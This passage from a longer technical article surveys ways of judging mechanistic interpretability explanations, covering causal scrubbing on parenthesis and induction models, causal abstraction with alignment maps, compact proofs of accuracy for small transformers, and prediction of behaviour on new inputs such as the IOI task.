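Here $L_{\text{model}}$ is the intact model's loss and $L_{\text{random}}$ is a baseline.

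### Balanced parentheses

The first real test was on a three-layer transformer, with two heads per layer, that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced, like "(())", or unbalanced, like "())(". Chan and colleagues had already studied it by hand and believed that it makes two checks. The count check is whether the string has as many opening as closing parentheses. The horizon check is whether, reading from right to left, there are at least as many closing as opening parentheses at every point. The string "())(" passes the count check but fails the horizon check at the first parenthesis read. They thought that a head in layer 0 computes the fraction of opening parentheses from each position to the end of the string, that one head in layer 1 and one in layer 2 output the result of the count check, and that the other head in layer 2 outputs the result of the horizon check.

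Each test of their simplest hypothesis uses five inputs. The reference input supplies only the right answer. Each of the two counting heads gets its own input that has the same result as the reference on the count check. The horizon head gets one that has the same result on the horizon check, and the rest of the model gets a random string.

| Hypothesis | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
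| Two heads report the count check, one reports the horizon check | 88% | 88% |
| The counting heads also check that the string starts with "(" | 93% | 91% |
| As in row 2, and the counting heads rely on the layer-0 head | 88% | 87% |
| As in row 3, and the layer-0 head encodes the share along one direction | 88% | 87% |
| As in row 2, and the horizon head combines a separate check at every position | 77% | 85% |
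| As in row 5, with a better description of the layer-0 head's attention | 84% | 88% |
| Rows 4 and 6 together | 72% | 82% |

Correcting a feature raises the score, as in the second row, and making the hypothesis more specific usually lowers it. The test can also miss a wrong feature. The one in the first row still scored 88% because it agrees with the right feature on most strings. Chan and colleagues admit that someone who saw only that result would not have known the hypothesis needed improving.

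The percentages also make the hypotheses look better than they are. The baseline shuffles the model's outputs among the strings, and because the model is very confident, its shuffled answers are often confidently wrong, with a loss of 4.30. About 26% of the strings are balanced, so a model that ignored its input and always gave a 26% chance of "balanced" would have a loss of about 0.57, which counts as 87% recovered. The complete hypothesis in the last row has a higher loss, 1.22. Its accuracy of 82% is better than the 74% available from always answering "unbalanced", but the intact model gets 99.99%. Chan and colleagues warn that the percentage means little as a fraction and is useful mainly for comparing hypotheses.

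### Induction

The second test was on the induction heads of a two-layer language model made only of attention heads. In the "Dursley" example, the model reads the name as "D", "urs" and "ley". The usual account is that the induction head at the second "urs" finds the earlier "ley" through information a previous token head left there, and copies it to the output. According to this account, the induction head's query (what it looks for) comes only from the current token, its key (what it matches against) comes only from the previous token head, and its value (what it copies) comes only from the token at the position the head attends to.

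Chan and colleagues tested this on text where induction tends to help. The model's loss was 0.160, and it rose by 0.053 to 0.213 when the induction heads ran on an unrelated text. Tested separately, the claim about values recovered 90% of that increase, the claim about keys 79%, and the claim about queries 51%. Tested together, the three recovered 35%. These percentages are shares of the increase in loss, so they aren't comparable with those for parentheses.

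| Hypothesis about the induction heads' inputs | Recovered |
|---|---|
| The usual account | 35% |
| All layer-0 heads contribute, through their average attention to the current and previous token | 62% |
| Queries and keys use the last three tokens | 76% |
| The previous token head and three heads that attend to copies of the current token run as normal | 91% |
| Those three heads act as if they attended only to the current token, and the previous token head goes back to its average attention | 86% |
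| The previous token head also behaves differently at certain tokens, such as after quotation marks | 89% |

Letting four heads run as normal explains nothing about them, so Chan and colleagues deliberately accepted the drop from 91% to 86% to explain what the three copying heads do.

The usual account picks out heads that matter here, but it recovers barely a third of their contribution because it is wrong about what they read. This is the best evidence for the view that a list of parts isn't enough. It may not have surprised specialists, though, since some of the researchers who first described induction heads came close when Chan and colleagues asked them to guess the score. Most of these hypotheses are also about which paths carry information, not which feature a path carries, so the experiment resembles a very fine-grained edge ablation. Only the hypothesis in the last row groups activations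 by a feature, by treating all the "atypical" tokens as interchangeable.

### Causal abstraction

Scrubbing makes only swaps that should have no effect. In causal abstraction, researchers also make swaps that should change the output and check whether it changes in the predicted way. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) note that we know every low-level detail of a network but still don't understand it. They ask when a simple algorithm counts as a faithful simplification of those details.

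The basic experiment is the interchange intervention. In the toy model, we can use a base input (1, 2, 5), for which the answer is "false", and a source input (8, 0, 4). In the algorithm, we replace the value of "$z_1 > 3$" on the base input with its value on the source input. This changes the value from false to true, and the algorithm's output becomes "true". In the network, we copy A's activation from the source run into the base run. If A does represent "$z_1 > 3$", the network should now output "true" as well. The same two inputs determine both interventions, so we don't have to work out which activation stands for "true".

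The same experiment works for the simple rule that solves IOI. If a researcher copies the signal for the repeated name from a sentence in which Mary does the giving into the sentence in which John does, the rule discards "Mary" and outputs "John". A network that follows the rule should do the same.

The full definition asks for more than matching outputs. Write $L$ for the network and $H$ for the algorithm. Let $\tau$ translate a state of the network into a state of the algorithm, and let $\omega$ translate an intervention $i$ on the network into one on the algorithm. The algorithm is an exact abstraction if, for every intervention allowed,

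$$\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Solve}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

where $\mathrm{Solve}$ gives the values of all the variables once the computation has run. In words, intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating first and intervening on the algorithm. As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, this doesn't yet show where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is. For that, researchers add an alignment. They divide the network's variables into separate blocks, one for each variable of the algorithm and one for leftovers, and give each block a function that reads off the variable's value.

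A trained network will rarely satisfy the equation exactly, so Geiger and colleagues also define approximate abstraction, which makes faithfulness a matter of degree. The usual measure is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. It is weaker than the equation because it ignores the intermediate values. An algorithm can score 100% even if it includes steps that the network never carries out, provided those steps don't affect the output.

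Scrubbing uses the hypothesis only to choose the swaps, then compares the model's output with the right answers, not with the hypothesis's own output. Suppose somebody claims that A and B each represent the entire input and that D uses only A. This false hypothesis gets a perfect score under scrubbing, because A's activation can be replaced only by one from an identical input, so no swap takes place. An interchange intervention shows that the hypothesis is false. With (5, 6, 7) as the base and (1, 2, 5) as the source for A, the hypothesis predicts "false", but the network still outputs "true" because B still responds to the 6.

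In other respects scrubbing is the stricter test. It gives every path through the network its own input, so a single run can mix more inputs than ordinary swaps allow. Each method therefore accepts some hypotheses that the other rejects.

### Objections and replies

Giving every path its own input can take a lot of computation. In GPT-2 small, even ignoring the MLP blocks, a signal can pass through any of 12 heads in each of 12 layers or skip the layer, which makes $13^{12}$ paths, or about 23 trillion. In practice the amount of computation depends on the hypothesis, because the recursion branches only at nodes marked as important in the hypothesis, and the simplest parenthesis hypothesis needed only five inputs. But the computation can still grow exponentially as the hypothesis becomes more detailed, and under this view a hypothesis should be detailed. An interchange intervention takes about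 as much computation as a few ordinary runs, but the number of possible combinations of swaps also grows exponentially, so researchers test a sample.

Another objection is that an average loss can hide a change in what the model computes. Under the simplest parenthesis hypothesis, the scrubbed model was heavily biased towards "unbalanced", with a loss of 1.31 on balanced strings and 0.25 on unbalanced ones. The intact model has almost no such bias. Chan and colleagues considered comparing the whole distribution of outputs but decided against it, because an explanation would then have to account for noise in the model's behaviour, and because even a perfect match wouldn't show that the claims about the internals were true. The second reason is right. Noise is a reason not to demand a perfect match, but it doesn't justify relying on a single average, since the separate losses for the two kinds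 of string revealed the bias.

Errors can also cancel. Chan and colleagues imagine an induction head that adds 10 to the right answer's logit, an inhibitory head that subtracts 3, and other components that add 3. A hypothesis that mentions only the induction head correctly predicts a total of 10, even though it leaves out everything else. They think an exact cancellation is unlikely by chance, but it could easily happen if a researcher keeps adding helpful parts until the score looks right. IOI has heads that work against the answer, so the case is plausible.

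A false hypothesis can even make the model look better than it is. In another of their examples, a model is asked for the last bit of a number's hash (a scrambled code that it can't compute). In easy mode, a right guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard mode, a right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. "I don't know" always scores 0. The model follows the best strategy, which is to guess in easy mode and say "I don't know" in hard mode, and earns 0.25 points on average. Suppose the hypothesis falsely claims that the model outputs the correct answer in hard mode. Scrubbing may then replace a hard input with any input for which the hypothesis gives the same output, and half of these are easy inputs on which the model guessed that answer. The scrubbed model scores 5 on hard inputs and about 2.6 overall. The correct answers come from the choice of replacement inputs, and the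 model still can't compute them.

The parenthesis experiments produced a similar effect by accident. When Chan and colleagues split the horizon head's input at each position into several pieces and drew the pieces from different strings, the score rose from 77% to 84%, although the hypothesis had become more specific. They decided the gain wasn't legitimate, because mixing the pieces had diluted stray signs of imbalance that the hypothesis failed to explain.

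To fix this, they propose letting an opponent add claims to the hypothesis. The combined hypothesis allows only the swaps that both sides allow, and if an addition changes the score a lot, the original left out something that matters. This works in all three cases. An opponent who adds the inhibitory head brings the predicted 10 down to 7. One who adds that the game mode matters stops the swaps between easy and hard inputs. One who requires drawing the pieces together brings the 84% back to 77%. But the scheme has a problem that Chan and colleagues couldn't solve. Researchers may redraw the model as any graph that computes the same function, so the two sides can choose incompatible graphs.

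The test may also be too strict for any hypothesis that a person could hold in mind. The complete account of the parenthesis model recovered only 72%, even though the network is tiny and a few lines of code can solve its task. This is partly because errors add up. The horizon head gets a separately drawn input at each of up to 40 positions, and a hint of imbalance at any one of them can change the answer. Chan and colleagues can reply that a hypothesis may be as vague as its author likes, so a modest but true claim can still pass. They also used low scores to find what they had missed, such as the parenthesis model's use of the last character. But they concede that much of what a powerful model does may have no explanation that people can understand. In that case, a strict test would correctly show that every short explanation is incomplete, but it wouldn't help anyone choose among them.

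### How freely may the explanation read the network?

To run an interchange intervention, researchers must decide where in the network a variable is. Early researchers guessed, and Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* notes that a researcher who tested the wrong alignments could miss a structure that was there. Networks also tend to spread a variable over many neurons, so swapping whole neurons may not isolate it. Distributed alignment search (DAS) addresses both problems by learning new coordinates for the activations. To make a swap, researchers convert both activations to the new coordinates, exchange some of the coordinates, and convert back.

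*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) calls the translation $\phi$ the alignment map. It has to be invertible. In most work it is also linear, for example a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require that. Sutter and colleagues prove that if $\phi$ can be any invertible function, any network aligns perfectly with any algorithm for the task under fairly weak assumptions. These include that different inputs produce different activations, and that every possible output can be reached from some activation at each layer.

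These two assumptions suggest why the result holds. If every input produces a distinct activation, the activation identifies the input, so a flexible enough map can compute any of the algorithm's variables from it. After the swap, the map can output an activation that makes the rest of the network produce the algorithm's answer. In that case, the map has done the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

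This happened in their experiments. On IOI, alignment maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights. They could also align the IOI algorithm with the smallest models in the Pythia family, which can't do the task. Formally, an abstraction must also match the network's output on ordinary inputs, and an untrained model would fail that test. But interchange intervention accuracy measures the output after a swap, when the map has helped set the activation. In a simpler task about whether pairs of objects are equal, earlier work with linear maps had found that the first layer was easier to align than later ones. That difference disappeared with more powerful maps, so it partly reflected the choice of map.

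Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. If researchers allow only linear maps, they may miss variables that the network encodes in some other way. If they allow any map, a perfect score means nothing, and there is no principled limit in between. (There is also a converse problem, in which several algorithms fit one toy network.) Scrubbing avoids this dilemma as long as it exchanges whole activations. But its users may also rewrite the model to split an activation into a meaningful part and a remainder, as Chan and colleagues did for the share of opening parentheses, and then they too must choose which maps to allow.

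Linearity is the obvious restriction, and there is some evidence for it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had found a pretrained large language model that realises a causal variable non-linearly. The known exceptions come from smaller systems, such as recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences. Sutter and colleagues cite several papers as strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. Both claims can be true, since a network may encode a concept in a form it doesn't use. But if researchers have mostly searched with linear maps, their failure to find non-linear variables is weak evidence that none exist.

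Another safeguard is to fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network. If the map does equally well there, its score is not evidence of what the network learned. Sutter and colleagues' results suggest that this comparison can be informative, because simpler maps could achieve a perfect score on IOI as training progressed.

*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even some linear maps can link causally unrelated features so that together they imitate the hypothesized variable. In one task, the map made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. Comparing the model with an untrained copy might not reveal this, because the trained model may well have learned to represent gender even if it doesn't use gender to choose the verb. Rotations alone failed to find meaningful variables in tasks that needed a richer map, but adding another linear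 step made spurious pathways more likely.

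## The view that an explanation should shorten a proof about the model

A false hypothesis can earn a high score under causal scrubbing, as happened with the model that can't compute a hash. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes a standard under which this can't happen. A researcher uses the explanation to prove a lower bound on the model's accuracy on a stated set of inputs. The explanation is better when the bound is closer to the true accuracy and the proof is shorter.

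Understanding shortens proofs in ordinary mathematics too. Checking all 250,000 pairs of odd numbers below 1,000 would prove that each pair has an even sum. Knowing that every odd number is an even number plus one shortens the proof to a line of algebra.

### What the proof contains

Let $M$ be a model, $D$ a distribution of inputs $t$ with their right answers $l$, and $f$ a score that is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The theorem is

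$$\mathbb{E}_{(l,t)\sim D}\left[f(l, M(t))\right] \ge b$$

where the left side is the model's true accuracy and $b$ is the bound. The proof has two parts. One is a computer program that reads a model's weights and outputs a number. The other is a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Running the program on a particular model then gives $b$. The argument is short compared with the run, so Gross and colleagues measure the length of the proof by the amount of computation in the run.

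At one extreme, the program can try every input. This brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy and needs no understanding of the model, but it is very long. At the other extreme, a program that always outputs 0 is valid and takes almost no computation, but its bound is vacuous, meaning useless. An explanation helps by letting the program skip work. If a researcher claims that some part of the model hardly matters, the program needn't compute that part exactly, but it has to allow for the part's worst possible effect. Gross and colleagues call this a pessimal ablation. Unlike resample ablation, it replaces the part's output with whichever value lowers accuracy most.

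This standard combines faithfulness, compactness and scope. If a simplification is unfaithful because it leaves out something important, the allowance for error grows and the bound drops. Compactness is measured by the amount of computation the proof requires, though researchers also use other measures of simplicity. Stating the theorem requires specifying which inputs it covers, and this sets the scope.

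### A transformer that finds the largest number

Gross and colleagues tested the idea on transformers that read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each has one layer with one attention head, no MLP block, and vectors of length 32. The $64^4$ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, are few enough to check them all. The researchers trained 151 such models from different random starting points, each on less than 2.5% of the inputs. The models' average accuracy over all inputs was 99.92%.

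Information can affect the output in three ways. The query–key circuit determines how much the last position attends to each number. The output–value circuit determines what the head copies from the numbers it attends to. The direct path carries the last number to the output without going through the head.

The models attend mostly to the largest number and copy it. Increasing a number by one makes the head attend to it about 3.4 times as much. Copying works except for numbers up to about 6, and only about one input in 7,000 consists entirely of those. The order of the numbers and the direct path have little effect.

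### Three kinds of proof

The brute-force proof runs the model on every input. The computation it requires grows as $v^{k+1}kd$, where $v$ is the vocabulary size, $k$ is how many numbers each input contains (here four) and $d$ is the length of the vectors. Each additional number in the input therefore multiplies the computation by more than 64.

The cubic proof uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. Roughly speaking, in the input (12, 30, 50, 7), a mixture of 12s and 30s can't interfere with the model's answer more than the worse of the two can by itself. Gross and colleagues prove a version of this for all models with this design. If the model is right on (12, 12, 50, 7), on (30, 30, 50, 7), and on the other inputs that keep the 50 and the final 7 and use at most one further number from the original, then it is also right on (12, 30, 50, 7). The program therefore needs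 to consider only combinations of the largest number, the last number and one other. It also assumes the worst possible order, since order hardly matters.

The saving is greater for longer inputs. For models that find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about $2^{70}$ times as much computation as training GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4%.

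The subcubic proofs avoid checking every combination of three numbers, so they have to use more of the explanation. Because attention depends mainly on a number's size, the program can treat all numbers far enough below the largest as one group. It assumes that the head copies the most harmful number in the group and, separately, that the group draws as much attention as any of its members could. If another number is too close to the largest, the program counts the input as an error.

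Taking the worst case of each part separately can make the bound weaker than necessary. Suppose one part of the model adds 5 to the right answer's score when the last number is even and subtracts 5 when it is odd, and another part does the reverse. The two always cancel, but a program that finds each part's minimum separately gets −5 twice and allows for a loss of 10, which would require the last number to be both odd and even. Gross and colleagues reduce this problem by splitting one part into a small remainder and an average effect for each value of the number both parts depend on. They add the average to the other part before taking the minimum. This raised the subcubic bound from 34.9% to 70.2%.

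| Proof | Cost grows as | Estimated operations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $v^{k+1}kd$ | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | $v^3k^2$ | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Subcubic | $v^2k^2 + v^2d$ | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Subcubic, low-rank query–key matrix | $v^2k^2 + vd^2 + v^2d$ | $2^{22}$ | 67.5% |
| Subcubic, cheapest treatment of that matrix | $v^2k^2 + vd + v^2d$ | $2^{21}$ | 31.6% |

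The proofs in the last two rows reduce computation only for the query–key circuit. The term $v^2d$ remains because the researchers found no way to bound the output–value circuit with less computation. They think this is partly because they don't understand how it copies 64 different numbers through vectors of length 32. The ranking of the proofs can depend on how one measures length. The fourth proof scales better than the third on the query–key circuit, but on a model this small it takes about twice as many operations.

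*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* compares 102 proof strategies and finds that those using more of the explanation give worse bounds. These proofs are shorter, but their bounds are worse because the explanation is only approximately true. To test whether a better explanation gives a better bound, we have to compare proofs of the same length.

### The rank-1 test

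The query–key matrix is a 64-by-64 table that gives the raw attention score from each possible last number to each number in the input. According to the explanation, the score depends only on the size of the number receiving attention, so all the rows should be the same. Such a table has rank 1, which means that each entry is the product of one value for its row and one for its column, so 128 values can replace the 4,096 entries.

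Any matrix is a sum of rank-1 matrices whose sizes are given by its singular values. In the trained models, the largest singular value averaged about 7,800 and the next about 13. The row values of the largest rank-1 matrix were almost constant and its column values rose with the number, as the explanation predicts.

The ratio of these two singular values varied from model to model, so Gross and colleagues could compare proofs of the same type on models that fit the explanation to different degrees. The bounds were tighter for models whose matrix was closer to rank 1. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, the ratio accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound.

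This is the most direct evidence that the bound measures faithfulness as well as effort, but the effect is small. A model whose ratio was one standard deviation above average had a bound about 2.6 percentage points higher. All 151 models work in nearly the same way, so the experiment compares good approximations with slightly better ones. It doesn't show how much the bound would drop for an explanation that was wrong about the mechanism.

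### Errors that add up

The drop from 67.5% to 31.6% in the table comes from a problem that Gross and colleagues consider a major obstacle to the method. The query–key matrix is the product of four smaller matrices, and multiplying them out takes a lot of compute. A proof that uses less compute separates each of the four into a few simple patterns and a remainder. The remainders look like random noise, and their product is small, but a program that doesn't multiply them has to allow for errors that might reinforce one another.

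In the model that they studied most closely, the remainders change the difference between two raw attention scores by less than 1.85. Increasing a number by one changes its raw score by about 7, so the true error is too small to make the model prefer a smaller number. These are the limits that different methods could prove:

| Method | Limit on the error |
|---|---|
| Multiply everything out | 1.85 |
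| Multiply some of the matrices, bound the rest | 5.7 |
| Bound each matrix by its largest singular value | 43 |
| Bound the differences within rows, matrix by matrix | 97 |
| Bound each matrix by the size of all its entries (Frobenius norm) | 2,732 |

With a limit of 97, the program can't rule out that a number up to 13 below the largest gets more attention than the largest. With a limit of 2,732, it can't rule out anything, because the whole range from 0 to 63 accounts for only about 440 points.

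Adding more layers would presumably make this worse, because in the worst case the errors could reinforce one another at each layer. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, human-understandable explanation of why the errors don't do this in practice. They also argue that difficulties in proving things about a network are difficulties in understanding it. These two claims are in tension. If the noise has no short explanation, a loose bound may be the best that any explanation can achieve, so a researcher can't conclude from a loose bound that a better explanation exists.

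Gross and colleagues suggest giving up worst-case guarantees and estimating the typical case instead. Unrelated errors mostly cancel, so the sum of 100 errors of size 1 with random signs is typically about 10, although it could be 100. They point to work by Christiano, Neyman and Xu on heuristic arguments, which treat quantities as independent unless there is a reason to think otherwise. Such an estimate could come much closer to the real error without multiplying everything out. But if the errors reinforce each other on some inputs and nobody has noticed, the estimated accuracy will be higher than the true accuracy, and avoiding that was the main advantage of a proof.

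### Comparing rival explanations

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) used proofs to compare explanations that different researchers had given for the same kind of network, whereas the largest-number study compared versions of one explanation. The network takes two rearrangements of five objects and outputs the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing both. There are 120 rearrangements, which form the group $S_5$, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. The network has one hidden layer and no attention.

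Stander and colleagues had earlier explained these networks through cosets, sets of rearrangements that share a feature, such as moving the first object to the third place. Each neuron responds in nearly the same way to all members of a coset. Chughtai and colleagues had instead proposed that the network represents rearrangements as matrices and multiplies them, but they hadn't worked out how the neurons do the multiplication.

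Wu and colleagues found that each rearrangement acts on a small set of vectors by swapping them around. In the simplest case there are five evenly spaced vectors. For inputs $x$ and $y$, a circuit gives a possible answer $z$ the score

$$-\sum_{b,\,b'} b^\top \rho(x^{-1} z\, y^{-1})\, b' \;\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[a^\top (b - b')\right]$$

Here $b$ and $b'$ run over the vectors in the set, $\rho$ turns a rearrangement into a matrix, $a$ is a fixed vector, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. If $z$ is the right answer, $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$ is the rearrangement that leaves everything in place. The product $b^\top \rho\, b'$ is then largest when $b$ and $b'$ are the same vector, but the ReLU factor is 0 in those terms, so the largest products add no penalty. A wrong answer moves some of the vectors, so large products fall on terms where the ReLU factor is positive, and those terms add a penalty.

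The score depends on the inputs and the answer only through $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$. A network that followed the formula exactly would be right on every input if it was right on one, so a program can check this idealised network with a single run. The program then calculates how far the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones. Suppose the right answer leads by 5 points in the idealised network. If the difference can reduce that lead by at most 3 points, the real network must also be right. If it could reduce the lead by 6, the program doesn't count the input as correct. The share of inputs that pass is a lower bound on the real network's accuracy.

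Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks and wrote a program of this kind for their own explanation and another for the coset explanation.

| Program | Average proven accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Wu and colleagues' explanation | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| Coset explanation | 0% | not reported |

The bound averaged 50.4%, but it was near 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the others. Wu and colleagues looked at the failures and found that many of these networks didn't fit their explanation. In some, the vector $a$ wasn't the same in every term, and in others, some pairs of vectors were missing. Among the 55 networks with neither problem, the average bound was 91.7%. Wu and colleagues learned from the failed proofs that they understood only about half of their networks, even though all 100 had the properties that the two earlier papers described.

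The result for the coset explanation is harder to interpret. Its observations about single neurons are correct, but they leave much of the network's behaviour unspecified, so the program had to use the worst case for all of it. Turning an informal explanation into a program also takes judgement, and here the supporters of one explanation wrote the program for its rival. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the program's assumptions may have been more pessimistic than necessary. They conclude that a tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but a loose one is only weak evidence against it.

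Wu and colleagues think interventions have the opposite weakness, because a wrong explanation can pass them. Stander and colleagues had supported the coset explanation by changing parts of the network and measuring the effect. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network for which that explanation couldn't be true, and the results went in the same direction. So the interventions might have refuted the explanation, but passing them was only weak evidence for it.

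### Does a short proof give a person understanding?

A program can exploit a pattern that nobody has interpreted. In the largest-number models, the proofs need the query–key matrix to be close to rank 1, and a standard calculation finds the rank-1 approximation automatically. The proofs don't need anyone to notice that its column values rise steadily with the number, although a person can see from this how the model picks out the largest. Gross and colleagues say an automated search for short proofs couldn't be expected to supply such an observation unless the limit on length required it. They also say their proofs didn't lead to qualitatively new insights about the models, whereas Wu and colleagues did learn something new from proofs that failed.

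The theorem also needs a precise definition of success. For the largest of four numbers this is easy, and because the program bounds the accuracy on each group of inputs separately, the researchers can reweight the groups to cover other distributions. For IOI, someone could write down the templates and names and prove a bound for those sentences. But that bound wouldn't cover other sentences in which one person gives something to another, and nobody has a formal definition of the right continuation for text in general. (Searching for the worst inputs to a language-model circuit is a separate way to test its scope.)

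### How far the method has reached

The largest transformer in Gross and colleagues' study has a vocabulary of 128 and reads ten numbers. Its dimensions imply about 12,600 parameters, compared with roughly 124 million in GPT-2 small. The cubic proof guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.2% for models of this size.

Published work since then has extended the method to new tasks and components but doesn't appear to have gone beyond one-layer networks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studied networks that add numbers and keep only the remainder after division by a fixed number. Earlier researchers had described the rest of the mechanism but treated the MLP block as a black box, or had listed its output for every input, which compresses nothing. The paper explains the block as approximating an integral by a sum, and Wu and colleagues report that this made it possible to bound the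 error in linear time.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) calls compact proofs a "gold standard" for evaluating explanations, but says no one yet knows how to get useful bounds for much larger models. Larger models would add noise from superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so they interfere with one another. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (August 2026) still describes the approach as limited to small models.

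Other researchers also give formal guarantees, but they prove different things. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) finds circuits that provably agree with the model throughout a continuous region of inputs. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) certify whether an observation about attention on one input, such as which tokens receive the most, holds for all small changes to that input. Both guarantees cover a limited region around particular inputs, whereas a compact proof bounds accuracy over a whole distribution.

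*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses a solver, a program that either proves a statement or finds a counterexample. The solver can check, for example, whether a circuit makes the same decisions as a short symbolic program on every input in a declared set. Finding suitable circuits in trained models was difficult, so the project turned to building models that a solver could check.

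## The view that an explanation should predict behaviour on new inputs

A compact proof guarantees a model's accuracy only on the inputs that its theorem covers. Users also give the model inputs that nobody listed, so some researchers judge an explanation by whether it lets them predict what the model will do with those. They have to make the prediction before running the model, when it could still turn out to be wrong, because once they have seen the output they can usually find some story about heads and signals that fits it.

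### Three kinds of prediction

A researcher can use an explanation to predict the effect of changing an internal signal. Ablation tests, causal scrubbing and interchange interventions all check predictions of this kind. In their work on IOI, Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads carry two signals, the repeated name and its position, and that the position matters more. They suspected that the position came from the duplicate token and induction heads. If so, changing the output of those earlier heads to signal the wrong position should do about as much damage as changing the S-inhibition heads directly, while changing the name but not the position should do almost none. The wrong position did at least 88% as much damage as the direct change, and a different name did less than 8% as much.

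A researcher can also use the explanation to predict the model's answers on new inputs of the same kind, such as IOI sentences with new names. This exposes an explanation that fits only the prompts used to find it, but the task is often too easy. GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of IOI sentences, so someone who knows nothing about the circuit can predict the right name every time and almost always be correct.

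It is harder to predict whether the model will succeed or fail on out-of-distribution inputs, which are new kinds of input such as IOI prompts with an extra sentence or with names from another language. An explanation could help most with these inputs, because the model's past accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will handle them.

### Repeating the other name

The IOI circuit depends on detecting which name occurs twice. Wang and colleagues reasoned that the model should make more mistakes if both names did, and wrote prompts to test this. In one, John and Mary go to the store, the next sentence is "Mary had a good day", and the model then has to predict whom John gave a bottle of milk to. The right answer is still "Mary", but both names now occur twice, so detecting a repeated name no longer tells them apart.

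The extra sentence also makes the prompt longer and moves the first mention of the names further from the end, which alone might cause a small model to make mistakes. As a control, the researchers used the same templates but put the subject in the middle sentence, as in "John had a good day". These prompts are just as long, but "Mary" occurs only once.

| Prompts | Logit difference | Probability of the right name | Subject's logit is higher |
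|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI sentences | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of the subject ("John") | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of the indirect object ("Mary") | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

The extra sentence alone doesn't explain the errors, because the model did slightly better on the control, which was also longer, than on the original prompts. Its error rate rose more than thirtyfold when "Mary" was the repeated name. On a prompt with the average logit difference, "Mary" went from about 35 times as probable as "John" to about 3.4 times.

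The forecast was right about the direction of the change, but the circuit doesn't predict its size. A model that only discarded repeated names would have no basis for choosing between two of them, and should be wrong about half the time. GPT-2 small still ranked the right name above the other on 77% of the prompts, so something else must be helping it. Wang and colleagues say they don't fully understand what happens here. The S-inhibition heads attend to both the extra "Mary" and the second "John", which never happens on the sentences the team analysed.

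"Interpretability in the Wild" also concedes that someone could have found these prompts without the circuit, given enough effort. Anyone who guessed, without looking inside the model, that GPT-2 small avoids repeated names would have made the same forecast. The result supports the account of what the circuit computes, but it doesn't show that the 26 heads do the computing, because a different set of heads following the same rule would have given the same result. A forecast specific to the circuit might be that the usual margin returns when a researcher stops the S-inhibition heads from attending to the extra "Mary".

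### Falsifiable, reproducible and predictive

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the most explicit case for this view in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*. They argue that interpretability could become a way of evaluating models, alongside benchmarks, if its claims met three scientific standards. A falsifiable claim is one that some test could prove wrong. A reproducible claim holds up when researchers repeat the analysis or change the inputs slightly. A predictive claim lets researchers anticipate failures they haven't seen.

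In machine learning, "prediction" means a model's output, such as the next word. A theory's prediction is a statement about what should happen under given conditions if the theory is true, and a different result counts against the theory. GPT-2 small predicts "Mary" as the next word, whereas the IOI researchers used their explanation to predict that the model would become less sure of "Mary" when that name was repeated.

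Lee and colleagues illustrate why the other two standards aren't enough. Suppose a model has to choose a gender when translating "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish, and it chooses the masculine "el doctor". In its training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A researcher finds a neuron that causes the masculine form. The neuron may respond to doctors, in which case the model infers gender from a profession, or it may respond to men, in which case it shows no such bias. Both readings are testable, and both hold up however often the researcher repeats the experiment on similar data, because the two properties always occur together there. The readings predict different results for a sentence about a female doctor, where the neuron should be active if it responds to doctors and inactive if it responds to men.

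The argument rests on a hypothetical case, and the paper contains no experiment. It also rates four families of methods, including sparse autoencoders (which break activations down into a larger set of candidate features) and inspecting attention patterns, and finds that none meets all three standards. It doesn't rate circuits. They probably wouldn't do well on reproducibility, since Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026) complain in *From Circuit Evidence to Mechanistic Theory* that circuits often remain isolated findings, with no shared way to tell when two of them are evidence for the same mechanism.

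### Forecasting which rule a model has learned

Attention patterns fail all three standards in that rating, but one of the clearest successes in forecasting used them. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses, the same task Chan and colleagues' model performed. The researchers left out strings like "())(", on which counting the parentheses and checking their nesting give different answers, so a model could get every training string right by either rule.

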